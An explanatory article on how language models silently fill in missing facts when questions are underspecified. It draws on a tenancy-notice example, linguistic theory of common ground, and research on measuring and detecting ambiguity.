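# Making language models disclose the premises they inferred but were never told

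## What an inferred premise is

When people ask a question of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, they usually leave out some of the information needed to answer it. A question is *underspecified* when its correct answer depends on a fact that neither the question nor its context gives. A model that answers such a question anyway has to supply the missing fact itself, and that fact is called an *inferred premise*.

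Suppose somebody types "How much notice must I give to leave my flat?" The answer depends on the country, the type of tenancy and the terms of the agreement, none of which the user has given. It also depends on who is asking, since a landlord could type the same words to find out how much notice a tenant must get. In England alone, the notice a tenant must give depends on the tenancy type and the contract, and since 1 May 2026 a private tenant may have to give up to two months, according to *Tenant ends an assured or assured shorthold tenancy*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter. The UK government's guidance for landlords, *If your tenant wants to leave*, gives two months as both the most a landlord can ask for and the minimum where the agreement gives no period. Separate rules apply when a landlord wants the tenant to leave, and a companion guide, *Ending a tenancy*, covers them.

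A model can reply to the question in five ways.

| Reply | Definition | How it might read |
|---|---|---|
| Silent answer | An answer that rests on an inferred premise without mentioning it | "You must give two months' notice, in writing." |
| Stated assumption | An inferred premise that the model tells the user while answering | "Assuming you rent privately in England and your agreement sets no shorter period, two months, in writing." |
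| Conditional answer | A separate answer for each plausible reading or missing fact | "If you rent privately in England, whatever your agreement requires, up to two months, or two months if it gives no period. If you are the landlord, other rules apply." |
| Clarifying question | A question to the user that asks for the missing fact | "Which country is the flat in, and what does your agreement require?" |
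| Abstention | Declining to give a definite answer because the information does not support one | "I can't give you a figure without knowing where the flat is and how you rent it." |

The silent answer is correct for many people. But a tenant in England whose agreement asks for only one month's notice would pay an unnecessary month's rent if they followed it, and nothing in the reply would prompt them to check the agreement. The answer that states its assumption gives the same figure and adds one clause. That clause is a *disclosure*, which means telling the user about an inferred premise in any form that lets the user correct it. A conditional answer is also a disclosure. A clarifying question comes before the inference, and if the user supplies the fact, the model has nothing to infer. Abstention helps to the extent that it names what is missing, so a bare "I can't advise on legal matters"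 would not help the tenant.

Real replies mix these forms. *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025), an Amsterdam master's thesis on underspecified questions, reproduces some model replies that GPT-4 wrote for a dataset of requests a chatbot should not simply answer. When asked "who is the present chief of army", GPT-4 declines to answer, explains that the country is missing and asks for it. When asked "what grade is a 6 year old", it lists what the answer depends on, gives the American case (kindergarten or first grade) and warns that other countries differ, which is about half of a conditional answer.

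Huang also records a model filling the gap itself. Asked "When did we become a unified country?", Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model, took "we" to mean the United States. The mistake is easy to spot there, as Huang notes, but such mistakes are much harder to spot for a user who does not know the topic. A wrong assumption would also be harder to spot in the tenancy answer, because "two months" looks the same wherever the reader lives, whereas an answer about American history more or less reveals which country the model assumed.

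### Needed facts minus stated facts

A definition with some precision comes from software engineering, where a client's one-line requirement leaves a great deal to the builder. Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, which describes a system for finding unstated assumptions in such requirements, write

*A*(*R*) = *W*(*R*) ∖ *E*(*R*)

where *R* is the requirement, *W*(*R*) is the set of propositions that a competent software architect would need to assume or satisfy in order to build it correctly, and *E*(*R*) is the subset that the text states. The hidden assumptions *A*(*R*) are what remains after taking the second set away from the first.

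The same subtraction works for questions, with *W* as the set of things that must be true for the answer to be correct. For the answer "two months", *W* includes at least these: the flat is in England, the tenancy is an ordinary private one, the user is the tenant, the agreement sets no shorter period, and the new rules already apply. The user has said only that there is a flat and that somebody is to leave it, so *E* is almost empty and nearly all of *W* is inferred.

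Two things change when we move from requirements to questions. First, the set *W* now depends on the answer as well as the question. The answer "one month" would need an agreement that sets one month, and a looser answer ("up to two months for a private tenant in England, so check your agreement") needs fewer premises than a bare figure. Second, *W* has no natural end. For example, "two months" also requires that Parliament did not change the law this morning. Singh and colleagues use their competent architect to limit the list. For questions, a workable limit is to keep only the facts that would change the answer and that plausibly differ among the people who would type those words. Applying this limit takes judgement, so two careful readers can draw up different lists for the same question.

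The definition depends only on what the answer needs, so it applies whether the model represented England anywhere in its computation or merely produced the most familiar figure.

### Ambiguous words, false claims and invented facts

Ambiguity is the concept closest to an inferred premise. An *ambiguous question* is one whose words allow two or more readings with different answers. Huang's example is "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?", where the Giants may be a football team or a baseball team. The tenancy question has this type of ambiguity in "give to leave", which fits both the tenant's notice and the landlord's. The missing country is not an ambiguity, because no word in the question has both an English sense and a Scottish one. Singh and colleagues define a hidden assumption by this absence of any signal in the text, and give it as one reason why such assumptions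 are hard to find. Not all of their examples fit the definition. One is "quickly", which they read as a response within 200 milliseconds, but "quickly" is a vague word that appears in the text. "Patient data", from which an American developer should infer that health-privacy law applies, fits better.

Huang uses "underspecified" for a wider family, with four types:

- a missing component ("what's the capital?", with no country)
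- an undetermined word or reference (the Giants)
- an undetermined perspective (whether the First World War "broke out" in the political or the military sense)
- an undetermined standard (the "best" smartwatches)

For disclosure, ambiguous questions belong with questions that leave out details, since a model that silently takes "the Giants" to mean the football team has inferred a premise about what the user meant. The two kinds differ in how easily the user can supply the answer. A fan knows at once which Giants they meant, while a tenant asked for their type of tenancy may have to find the contract.

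An inferred premise comes from the model, unlike a false premise in a user's question. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, give the example of a man who believes that France has a king and asks how old the king is. His question contains a *presupposition*, something a speaker takes for granted without asserting it, and the cooperative reply is to reject it. They put similar questions about German parties to three models from 2024. One question was whether voters resented the fact that the far-right AfD does not favour permanent border controls between EU states. The AfD does favour them, but Llama-3-8B accepted the false premise and described the voters' anger. That premise was in the user's wording, so the model only had to check it against the facts, whereas an inferred premise is not in anyone's wording and may well be true.

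An inferred premise also differs from an invented fact, usually called a hallucination. If a model cites a housing statute that does not exist, the citation is wrong for every reader, and anyone with a law library can discover the error. If a model infers that the user's flat is in England, the premise is true for some users and false for others. A user can immediately say whether it is true for them if asked, but they could not find the answer in a library.

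### Why speakers leave things out

Leaving things out is normally good practice, because planning and producing words takes effort and a listener can recover a great deal from the situation. Huang, following work in linguistics, therefore treats underspecification as a feature of efficient communication between people. *Common ground* makes this safe. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, defines a proposition as common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe this, and so on. People can therefore know the same thing without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know her plans, but they aren't common ground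 because neither man knows that the other knows. If she had written to them jointly, they would be.

Common ground also grows without anybody announcing an addition to it. The philosopher David Lewis named this *accommodation* in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). He observes that it is surprisingly hard to say something unacceptable for lack of a presupposition, because when a remark requires a presupposition that was not already in place, the remark itself, within certain limits, brings it into existence. Lewis contrasts this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules and the count stays at three. In conversation, the presuppositions adjust to fit what was said, "provided that nobody objects".

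In an example from Stalnaker, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know she had a sister. He can tell from her remark that she takes this for granted, and he assumes she would know, so he comes to believe it too. Alice could foresee this, so she doesn't need to say "I have a sister" first.

The accommodation is harmless because Alice is the authority on her own family, and because her sentence displays the presupposition, so Bob could object if he knew better. Neither reason applies when a model answers the tenancy question without stating its premise. The model assumes something about the user's life, on which the user is the authority, and the answer "two months" does not display that assumption. Lewis's proviso does not protect the user here, because a user who cannot see the premise has no occasion to object,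 and their silence does not show that they accept it. Stalnaker calls a conversation whose participants presuppose different things a *defective context*, and he points out that a defect can go unnoticed by everyone in the conversation.

A friend talking to the tenant in person would rarely have this problem, because the friend knows which country they are in. A model has at best part of that background. Huang lists examples of what may be available to it: the date, a location derived from the user's internet address, and memories of earlier chats.

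A disclosure has to name the premise for the user to be able to correct it, as Stalnaker's other examples illustrate. Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?" Bob can correct her directly, or he can reply "She is ten months old", which corrects the mistake while answering her question. A model can likewise state its premises within an answer, using few extra words, as in "A private tenant in England gives up to two months". Bob may also let a mistake go when it doesn't matter, as when Alice identifies a philosopher at a party by his martini and the glass actually holds Perrier. In another example, Alice says "she is the senior senator from California" with a gesture that Bob cannot make out. He knows that she is presupposing something but not what, so he can neither accept it nor dispute it. A user has the same problem when a model adds "this may vary with your circumstances".

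The stakes are higher with software agents because they act as well as answer. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on Lewis's proviso to set a standard for when an agent should look up a fact and when it should ask.

### How common the problem is

Even the questions that researchers use to test models are often incomplete. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) used a classifier to look for underspecified questions among 3,824 from four standard benchmarks. The share it flagged ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, to 53.4% in FRAMES, whose questions chain several facts together. These percentages are rough, because the classifier, a small model called Qwen3-4B, agreed with expert labels on only 77% of a 150-question check. It also flagged some questions that omit nothing. One FRAMES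 question depends on the disease that killed the composer Franz Liszt's father, and the classifier flagged it because the cause of death is contested.

Still, the gaps affect the scores. When another model rewrote the flagged questions to fill in what was missing, GPT-4o's word-overlap score on those from Google searches rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 38.8% to 50.0%. These gains are an upper limit because the rewriting model had seen the reference answers.

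For actual users the largest source is a Stanford analysis of 249,834 conversations on the Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, worked from summaries that Anthropic's analysis tool produced, without reading the conversations themselves. They looked for *friction*, meaning anything that slows a user's progress toward a goal, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. They then sorted the conversations with friction by its source:

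| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| The user alone | 19.4% (18.8 points from saying too little, 0.6 from adversarial intent) |
| The model alone | 38.6% (including 28.5 points from limits of capability and 8.3 from hallucination) |
| Both: the user says too little and the model misreads the request | 42.0% |

When users alone cause friction, it is nearly always because they said too little. Saying too little also starts the friction in the largest group. Together the two groups make up about 61% of the conversations with friction, or three in ten of all conversations. Hallucination gets far more public attention but is the stated source in only 8.3% of the conversations with friction.

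In 49.7% of the conversations with friction (the same figure by coincidence), users corrected the misunderstanding directly, for instance by supplying the missing material, and 61.8% of those corrections had a productive outcome. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* interprets this favourably, as friction pushing people to clarify what they want. Some friction surely does this, though the model might have spared users a round of it by stating its assumption in the first reply.

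A language model did the labelling behind these numbers, and the researchers checked each category by hand on only ten conversations from another dataset, adjusting the instructions until the labels matched. "Saying too little" includes vague goals, and perhaps forgotten attachments, as well as missing facts. On the other hand, measuring friction misses gaps that never came to light. If a tenant read "two months", thanked the model and paid for a month too many, the conversation would count as one that went smoothly.

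## How a language model fills in what it was not told

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it either takes the likeliest token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Multiplying these along a whole reply gives p(answer | question), the probability of that answer given that question. If the question leaves out a fact, we can split this probability by the values the fact might have:

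p(answer | question) = Σ p(premise | question) × p(answer | question, premise)

The sum runs over the possible premises. The first factor is the weight the model puts on a premise after reading the question, and the second is the probability of the answer if the user had stated that premise.

Take the tenancy question again, with invented numbers and simplified rules. Suppose the only missing fact is the type of tenancy. A tenant on a rolling tenancy must give two months' notice, and a tenant on a fixed term cannot leave before it ends. The model puts 0.7 on a rolling tenancy and 0.3 on a fixed term, and would answer correctly if it knew which applied. Then:

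- p("two months") = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7
- p("not before the term ends") = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

If the software always chooses the likeliest answer, every user gets "two months" every time. The reply would be the same if the other answer's probability were 0.01 or 0.49 instead of 0.3. Ten random samples would show about seven of one answer and three of the other. The split would be exactly seven to three only 27% of the time, but all ten answers would match less than 3% of the time (0.7^10 is about 0.028). Someone who drew ten samples would therefore probably see that the answer was unsettled, but an ordinary user draws only one.

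The answer does not establish which premise the model used, either. Suppose the model wrongly answers "two months" a fifth of the time when it assumes a fixed term. The total probability of "two months" is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and about 8% of those replies come from the fixed-term premise.

The formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds whether or not the model selects a premise before it starts writing. The premise can be anything the answer depends on, including the user's motive for asking or a research agent's initial hunch.

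### Where the weights come from

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, measured something close to the first factor. They gave seven models, from Llama-3.1-8B (2024) to GPT-5.4 (2026), 60 short topics whose rules differ between countries, such as unemployment insurance. They presented each topic once in English and once in Chinese, without naming a country, and an annotator recorded which country's rules each reply used. When told to give a single answer, the models used American rules in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts.

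Chinese and American models both used American rules for most of the English topics. The three Chinese models did so for 81.1% of them, and the four American models for 69.6%. Wang and Suresh suggest that phrases like "income tax" mostly appear next to American institutions in English web text, though their audit could not test this. Their percentages are averages across many topics and models, not the probability for any one question. Still, when a tenant in Leeds asks a question in English, the model is probably somewhat inclined to assume the wrong country. In *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark of information-seeking queries, a reply that defaults to American law when the query names no country loses the point, unless it prominently labels the information as American or prompts the user to check local rules.

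A language model's tendency to fill in missing details is often useful. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models had to build what a speaker described, and some descriptions left details out. When the speaker relied on the listener to infer those details, a GPT model inferred them as intended in 98% of cases, a Claude model in 92.4% and a Gemini model in 88.8%. The models were given no examples and were not told to infer the details.

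Relying on the model to fill in what a prompt leaves out is less reliable for people who write prompts for software, because one prompt has to serve thousands of inputs. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 60 requirements that a developer might have for three products: a code explainer, a trip adviser and a writer of product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its product, and the study measured how often the outputs met the other ten. It tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and o3-mini, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

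Their headline figure is that models guess unspecified requirements 41.1% of the time. Each case is one unstated requirement under one prompt and one model, and it counts as guessed only if at least 98% of the outputs meet the requirement. The 41.1% is therefore the share of cases in which a model almost always does what the developer wanted. It does not measure how often models fill gaps with a guess, or how likely a given output is to be right, since a requirement that 90% of outputs meet counts as a failure. Models did best on requirements about format (70.7%) and worst on those that apply only under some condition (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather.

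Yang and colleagues also report that underspecified prompts are twice as likely to get worse when the model or the prompt changes. When they swapped one version of a model for another, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the share for stated ones. When they changed the prompt instead, accuracy varied more than twice as much on unstated requirements as on stated ones. When the prompt did not ask for output that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce it. In the formula, the weights on the premises are specific to one model version and one wording of the prompt, so a developer who found that the May version guessed well could not assume the August version would too.

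### Does missing information show up as uncertainty?

Statisticians have long used *multiple imputation* to handle gaps in data. They fill each gap several times with random draws from the plausible values and analyse each completed dataset separately. The results differ more when the data leave more uncertainty about the missing values. If some people in a health survey left out their weight, filling each gap with the average instead would make the weights vary too little and understate how many people are obese.

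van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, applies this standard to language models. The missing context takes the place of the missing weights, and each sampled answer takes the place of one analysis of a completed dataset. The model does the filling-in and the answering in a single pass, so no filled-in value is ever available to inspect. But the test carries over: the less information the model has, the more its answers should vary.

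He gave GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, 400 questions from SQuAD, a reading test in which a passage contains the answer. The model answered each question ten times at each of five levels of context, which ranged from none of the passage, through opening portions of it, to the whole passage. *Confidence* is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. *Entropy* is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each different answer. It is zero when all ten answers agree and rises as they vary more. A seven-three split between two answers has a confidence of 0.7 and an entropy of 0.61.

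Entropy did rise as the passage shrank, and the full passage removed about 80% of the entropy that the model showed without it. Confidence was a poor guide. Among 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy without it fell to 0.05 while confidence was still 0.52. (He chose those questions partly for their high entropy, so the full sample is the fairer test of entropy, and it shows the same direction.)

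The average doesn't show the cases that matter most for disclosure. On 41 of the 400 questions, the model was right with the passage and gave nearly the same wrong answer every time without it. When asked what AFC stands for, it said American Football Conference after reading about the Super Bowl. Without the passage, it named the Asian football body, and its samples gave almost no sign that another reading existed. Van Buuren calls this group "biased". Not all of the 400 questions are about inferred premises, though. When the model had to name the theme of Super Bowl 50 without the passage, its answers varied widely because it didn't know a fact about the world, whereas the AFC question left out something the user could have supplied in a word.

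Later evidence suggests that identical samples are common. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to pick A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It picked A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 0.7 and 0.3. They trace much of the problem to post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. In OLMo-2, a model whose intermediate versions are public, the distance between the requested and actual distributions grew at every stage, from 0.24 before post-training to 0.44 at the end, where 0 is a perfect match. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that the loss of variety can get worse as models get larger.

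In that experiment, GPT-4o was given the two probabilities, unlike in the tenant's case. Programming exercises are more similar to the tenant's case. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, all released in 2025, on ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of 378 short exercises. Each model wrote ten programs for each exercise. All ten behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the exercises, depending on the model and the type of flaw. One exercise asks for the maximum of a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept writing programs that return the largest number of any kind, but the exercise's author wanted the largest whole number.

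The formula therefore predicts the seven-three split for a model that keeps its weights at 0.7 and 0.3. After post-training, an assistant may behave as if the weights were 1 and 0. Ten matching answers are weak evidence in any case, because an alternative with a probability of 0.25 would fail to appear in ten draws about 6% of the time. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it takes about 300 matching samples to be 95% sure that the chance of a different answer is below 1%.

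The wording of a single reply does little to show whether the model guessed a missing premise, either. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, removed the subject from 142 factual questions. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe asked only about "this chief". Five open-weight models, among them Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, asked for the missing subject or declined on about a third of these prompts and answered the rest. Their error rate on the questions they answered was 52.0%, up from 39.1% when the subject was included. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions, only slightly more than the 22.3% for complete ones.

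### Guesses that look like knowledge

A filled-in premise can also mislead the people who score models. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) took exam-style finance questions in English and Chinese and deleted a premise that the answer needs, such as the valuation method or the accounting standard. Each edited question still reads like an exam question but is consistent with more than one answer.

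They first scored these questions against the old answer key, so a model was marked correct if its own assumption happened to lead to the old answer. GPT-5.1-mini scored 80.6% on the complete English questions and 89.0% on the incomplete ones, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 77.8% and 89.6%. These results show that a model can score very well on questions that have no justified answer. They don't show that deleting information helps, because the two sets do not match question for question.

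Replacing the old correct option with "none of the above" lowered GPT-5.1-mini's score from 89.0% to 68.2% in English and from 68.5% to 30.6% in Chinese. After the change, the five general-purpose models averaged 65.5% in English and 39.6% in Chinese. Each wrong answer was a specific option that the question did not support.

Choosing "none of the above", the correct option, is a less clear sign of caution than Dai and colleagues take it to be, because a model that silently restores the deleted premise, works out the old answer and cannot find it among the options will also choose it. Their check of the models' explanations is more informative. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose the correct option for 89.1% of the English questions but named the missing premise in only 20.7%. The best of the eight models they checked in this way, a small finance model called Fin-R1-7B,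 chose the correct option for 84.5% and named the missing premise in 42.5%.

In one of their examples, the same model fills the same gap differently in English and Chinese. GPT-5.1-mini was asked what an auditor should do next after finding a serious misstatement caused by fraud, but was not told which auditing standard applies. It chose two of the four measures in English, matching the answer key, and all four in Chinese. It did not mention a standard in either explanation.

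### Default behaviour and ability

None of this settles whether models fill gaps because they can't do otherwise or because nobody has told them not to. In a pilot study that bears directly on this question, *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models reference material and three-part questions. In most cases, the material covered only one or two of the parts. In one case, it included the facts that a visa holder pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what the payment buys. It would be easy to infer that healthcare is then free for the whole family.

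He ran each case with and without an added instruction to answer only from the material and to say when the material did not cover a part. The table gives the share of uncovered parts on which the model made an unsupported claim, as scored by Claude Haiku 4.5. The figures in brackets are from a stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Model | No instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 71% (85%) | 0% (2%) |
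| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 90% (93%) | 6% (9%) |

Such a large drop from such a small change means that the 71% and 90% are default rates. Both models could hold back. Haiku did so while still answering every part that the material covered, whereas Llama held back on 7% of the covered parts. Instructions can also have the opposite effect. In Wang and Suresh's audit, demanding one answer raised the share of American models' replies that committed to a single country from 37.1% to 75.6%.

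The pilot has only 30 cases, all written by one person, and its figures are not error rates, because a claim can be true and still count as unsupported. A pass does not always mean that the model disclosed a gap, since an answer that says nothing about an uncovered part passes just as one that says "the material doesn't say" does. Models also still added some smaller unsupported premises when given the instruction. For example, where the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, a model might answer the user with a flat "no", which assumes that the user's site is one of them. The stricter judge found such additions in 17% of Haiku's covered parts and 19% of Llama's with the instruction.

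The bigger difference from the tenancy question is that the reference material limits what the model may use. To obey the instruction, the model has to compare each part of the question with that material. The tenant supplies no such text, so the model would have to work out for itself that the type of tenancy matters and is missing. The low scores for naming the deleted premise in *RealFin* suggest that this is harder than withholding an answer, and that an instruction alone may not get the model to do it.

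## Detecting that a question leaves something out

A model can't reliably tell users what it assumed unless the model or a program around it detects that the question left something open. *Recognition* is a model's ability to detect that a question is underspecified or ambiguous. Researchers test for recognition, or make up for the lack of it, in five main ways.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical error |
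|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgement | The question | Ask the model whether the question is ambiguous or incomplete | Yes or no | Flags nearly everything or very little, depending on model and prompt |
| Disagreement | The question | Sample several answers and measure how much they vary | A number, such as entropy | Flags questions that the model merely can't answer, or that have many good answers |
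| Comparing readings | The question | Generate readings or candidate answers and check whether they conflict | A verdict, often with the readings | Misses any reading that the model does not generate |
| Taxonomy prompt | The question and a list of kinds of missing information | Ask the model which kind applies | A category | Finds a fault in complete questions |
| Solving for the missing variable | The problem as unknowns and rules | Look for the unknown whose value would settle the answer | The missing fact | Picks an unknown that does not settle the answer |

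### The questions researchers test on

To score a detector, researchers need questions whose gaps they already know. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset that most later work builds on. It contains 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Crowdworkers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question, then reworded the question slightly to fit each answer. For example, "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" could refer to the London premiere (4 November 2001) or the release in cinemas (16 November). More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had more than one answer. In a sample of 100, the most common cause was an unclear event (39%), such as which wedding a question refers to when a television couple marries informally in season 5 and legally in season 7.

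Many of these gaps become apparent only to someone who reads up on the subject. When two workers independently listed the answers to the same question, agreement between their lists scored only 60.8 out of 100. After a review stage, the lists scored 89 for agreement with the researchers' own on a sample of 50.

Later researchers have disputed some of the labels. AmbigQA labels "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous only because workers added different years to it, and Tang, Tomov and colleagues reject it for that reason in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026). In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues point out that the question of where the oldest bristlecone pine stands has a peak, a state and a country as answers, but these all describe one place.

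The systems that Min and colleagues tested are outdated, but the questions in their dataset are still in use. The answers come from Wikipedia, so the dataset is of little use for studying questions like the tenancy one, where the missing fact is about the user.

### Asking the model to judge

An early study tested indirectly whether models can detect that a sentence leaves something open. For *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024) built a dataset called DUST from 2,123 such English sentences, each paired with a fuller version, such as "Don't spend too much" and "Don't spend too much cash". They put each pair into a text that labelled one sentence as underspecified and the other as more specified, then swapped the labels and checked which text the model assigned a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.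 Mistral 7B (2023) favoured the correct labels 74% of the time and Llama 2 (2023) 65%, while the older OPT and GPT-2 scored 55% and 53%.

The 74% is better than it looks, because the models averaged only 75% on a control test that labelled sentences as positive or negative. They did worse when they had to interpret the sentences. A model should treat "The bag is on the chair. It is green" as leaving open whether the chair is green, but the models handled such sentences much like the fuller versions. DUST's results are also dated, since all the models it tested are from 2023 or earlier.

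Lee and colleagues compared several detectors on factual questions, using Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model. The scores below are F1 scores from 0 to 100. A detector scores high only if it finds most of the questions it is meant to detect and is usually right when it flags one.

| Detector | F1 on ambiguous questions | F1 on unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question-answering prompt | 3.7 | 68.8 |
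| Prompt with instructions about ambiguity | 45.3 | 69.2 |
| Answer first, then judge | 34.5 | 72.4 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 49.7 | 2.4 |
| Entropy of simulated users' intentions (Intent-Sim) | 48.7 | 15.9 |
| Taxonomy prompt | 45.3 | 69.9 |
| Conflict among answers (ARCHIVE) | 61.3 | 85.7 |

About a third of the test questions are ambiguous, so a detector that flags every question scores 49.7 and 0. The entropy detector did almost the same. The prompt with instructions did much better on Qwen2.5-14B, but with the same prompt Llama 2 7B called every question ambiguous and scored 49.7 and 0. Even a model that correctly judges a question ambiguous may not mention the gap when it answers.

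### Why answers disagree

Entropy alone cannot detect that a question leaves something out, because a model's answers vary for several reasons. A model may answer Tbilisi or Atlanta when asked for the capital of Georgia, because the question doesn't specify the country or the US state. It may give five different years for an obscure date because it lacks the information. It may also place the Colosseum in Rome, Italy or Europe, all of which are correct. Missing knowledge can also reduce variety, since a model that has information about only one Georgia will give the same capital every time.

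Adding a clarification separates a gap in the question from a gap in the model's knowledge. The procedure is to write several clarified versions of the question, sample answers to each, and pool all the answers. The entropy of the pool then splits into two parts:

H(answer) = I(answer; clarification) + H(answer | clarification)

The last term, the average entropy among answers to the same clarified version, measures the model's remaining uncertainty after the gap is filled. The other term on the right, the *mutual information*, measures how much the answer changes from one version to another, which is the part of the uncertainty due to the question.

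Suppose we ask the tenancy question in two versions, one for a rolling tenancy and one for a fixed term. A model that has learned the rules always answers "two months" to one and "not before the term ends" to the other. The pooled entropy is 0.69 and the entropy within each version is zero, so all the uncertainty comes from the question. A model that hasn't learned the rules might give each answer half the time to both versions. Its pooled entropy is also 0.69, but so is its entropy within each version, which means that clarifying the question hasn't reduced the uncertainty.

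The test can also catch a model that answers "two months" to the original question ten times out of ten, because its answer will change once the question mentions a fixed term. A 2024 method called ICE, which Tang and colleagues use as a baseline, works this way with clarifications that the model writes itself. Its weakness is that the model may choose the wrong clarifications. If they specify only the city, the answers will not change between versions, and the method will miss the gap about the type of tenancy or mistake it for a lack of knowledge in the model.

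### Looking for contradictions

Lee and colleagues define a question as ambiguous if it has two valid answers that cannot both be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta cannot both be the capital of the same Georgia. "Where is the Colosseum?" does not meet the definition, since Rome and Italy are both correct under one interpretation. Their detector, ARCHIVE, first uses a small classifier to pick out fragments such as "what is the". For every other question, a language model writes up to ten candidate answers as short statements. A second model labels each pair of statements as implication, contradiction or neither, and a classifier uses the question and the grid of labels to determine whether the question is ambiguous.

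The grid also helps distinguish invented answers from real ambiguity. An invented answer contradicts all the others, so the contradictions fill one row and one column, while a real ambiguity spreads them across the grid.

The comparison in the table favours ARCHIVE, because Lee and colleagues trained it on questions labelled by their own definition. But ARCHIVE also did best on a separate set of trivia questions, scoring 79.2 on the ambiguous ones against 71.1 for Intent-Sim. Lee and colleagues also removed questions whose answers depend on the user or change over time, such as "What's my IP address?", and this is a more serious limit for disclosure. They would probably have removed the tenancy question too.

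### Ambiguity relative to a model

All these detectors treat ambiguity as a property of the question. Tang and colleagues propose that it also depends on the model. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model has to choose between these answers only if it knows both films.

They write *W*(*x*) for the set of all correct answers to a question *x*. The set available to a particular model is

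*M*(*x*) = { *y* ∈ *W*(*x*) : *p*(*y* | *x*) > 0 }

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*, and "greater than zero" means in practice not negligible. The question is ambiguous in the world if *W* has more than one member, and ambiguous for the model if *M* does.

Nobody can read *M* off directly, so they estimate it with a procedure called CircleClar:

1. Ask the model six times to list every plausible answer, and merge the lists.
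2. For each answer, have the model write a clarified question to which that answer would be the only correct one.
3. Put the clarified question to the model ten times.
4. Keep the answer if it comes back at least six times and is the most common reply.

If the model proposes Sterling Holloway, writes a question about the 1967 film and then gives the same name as the answer, CircleClar keeps that answer. This check mainly removes wrong candidates. With Qwen3-4B, a small 2025 model, 63.5% of the answers CircleClar kept were right on average, compared with 39.8% for ICE.

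The results for larger models are mixed. On 100 carefully checked questions, CircleClar scored an F1 of 74.1 at recovering GPT-5.4-mini's set of answers, ahead of ICE's 63.9. For GPT-5.5, ICE scored higher, with 77.9 to CircleClar's 68.9, though Tang and colleagues had tuned ICE's cut-off for each model and dataset. CircleClar did best in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Most older detectors were close to chance at predicting whether a question was ambiguous for the model.

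Tang and colleagues suggest that a model should abstain if the estimated set is empty, answer if it has one member and ask if it has more. This rule is too lenient for disclosure. A model that knows only the 2016 film would answer "Scarlett Johansson", and a user who meant the 1967 film would get a wrong answer with no warning. The set also excludes readings that a model recognises but cannot answer. A model might know there was a 1967 film but not who voiced the snake, in which case it could still say which film its answer is about.

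### Listing what can be missing

A taxonomy prompt gives the model a list of the ways a question can be incomplete. Huang found that adding the four types from the Amsterdam thesis to the prompt significantly improved detection. The results depend heavily on which list is used. Lee and colleagues tried four taxonomies in the same prompt on Qwen2.5-14B, with questions that included fragments and came with supporting passages when available. Three earlier taxonomies scored between 66 and 70 on ambiguous questions but only 17 to 37 on unambiguous ones. Lee and colleagues' own taxonomy scored 75.3 on ambiguous questions and 64.8 on unambiguous ones.

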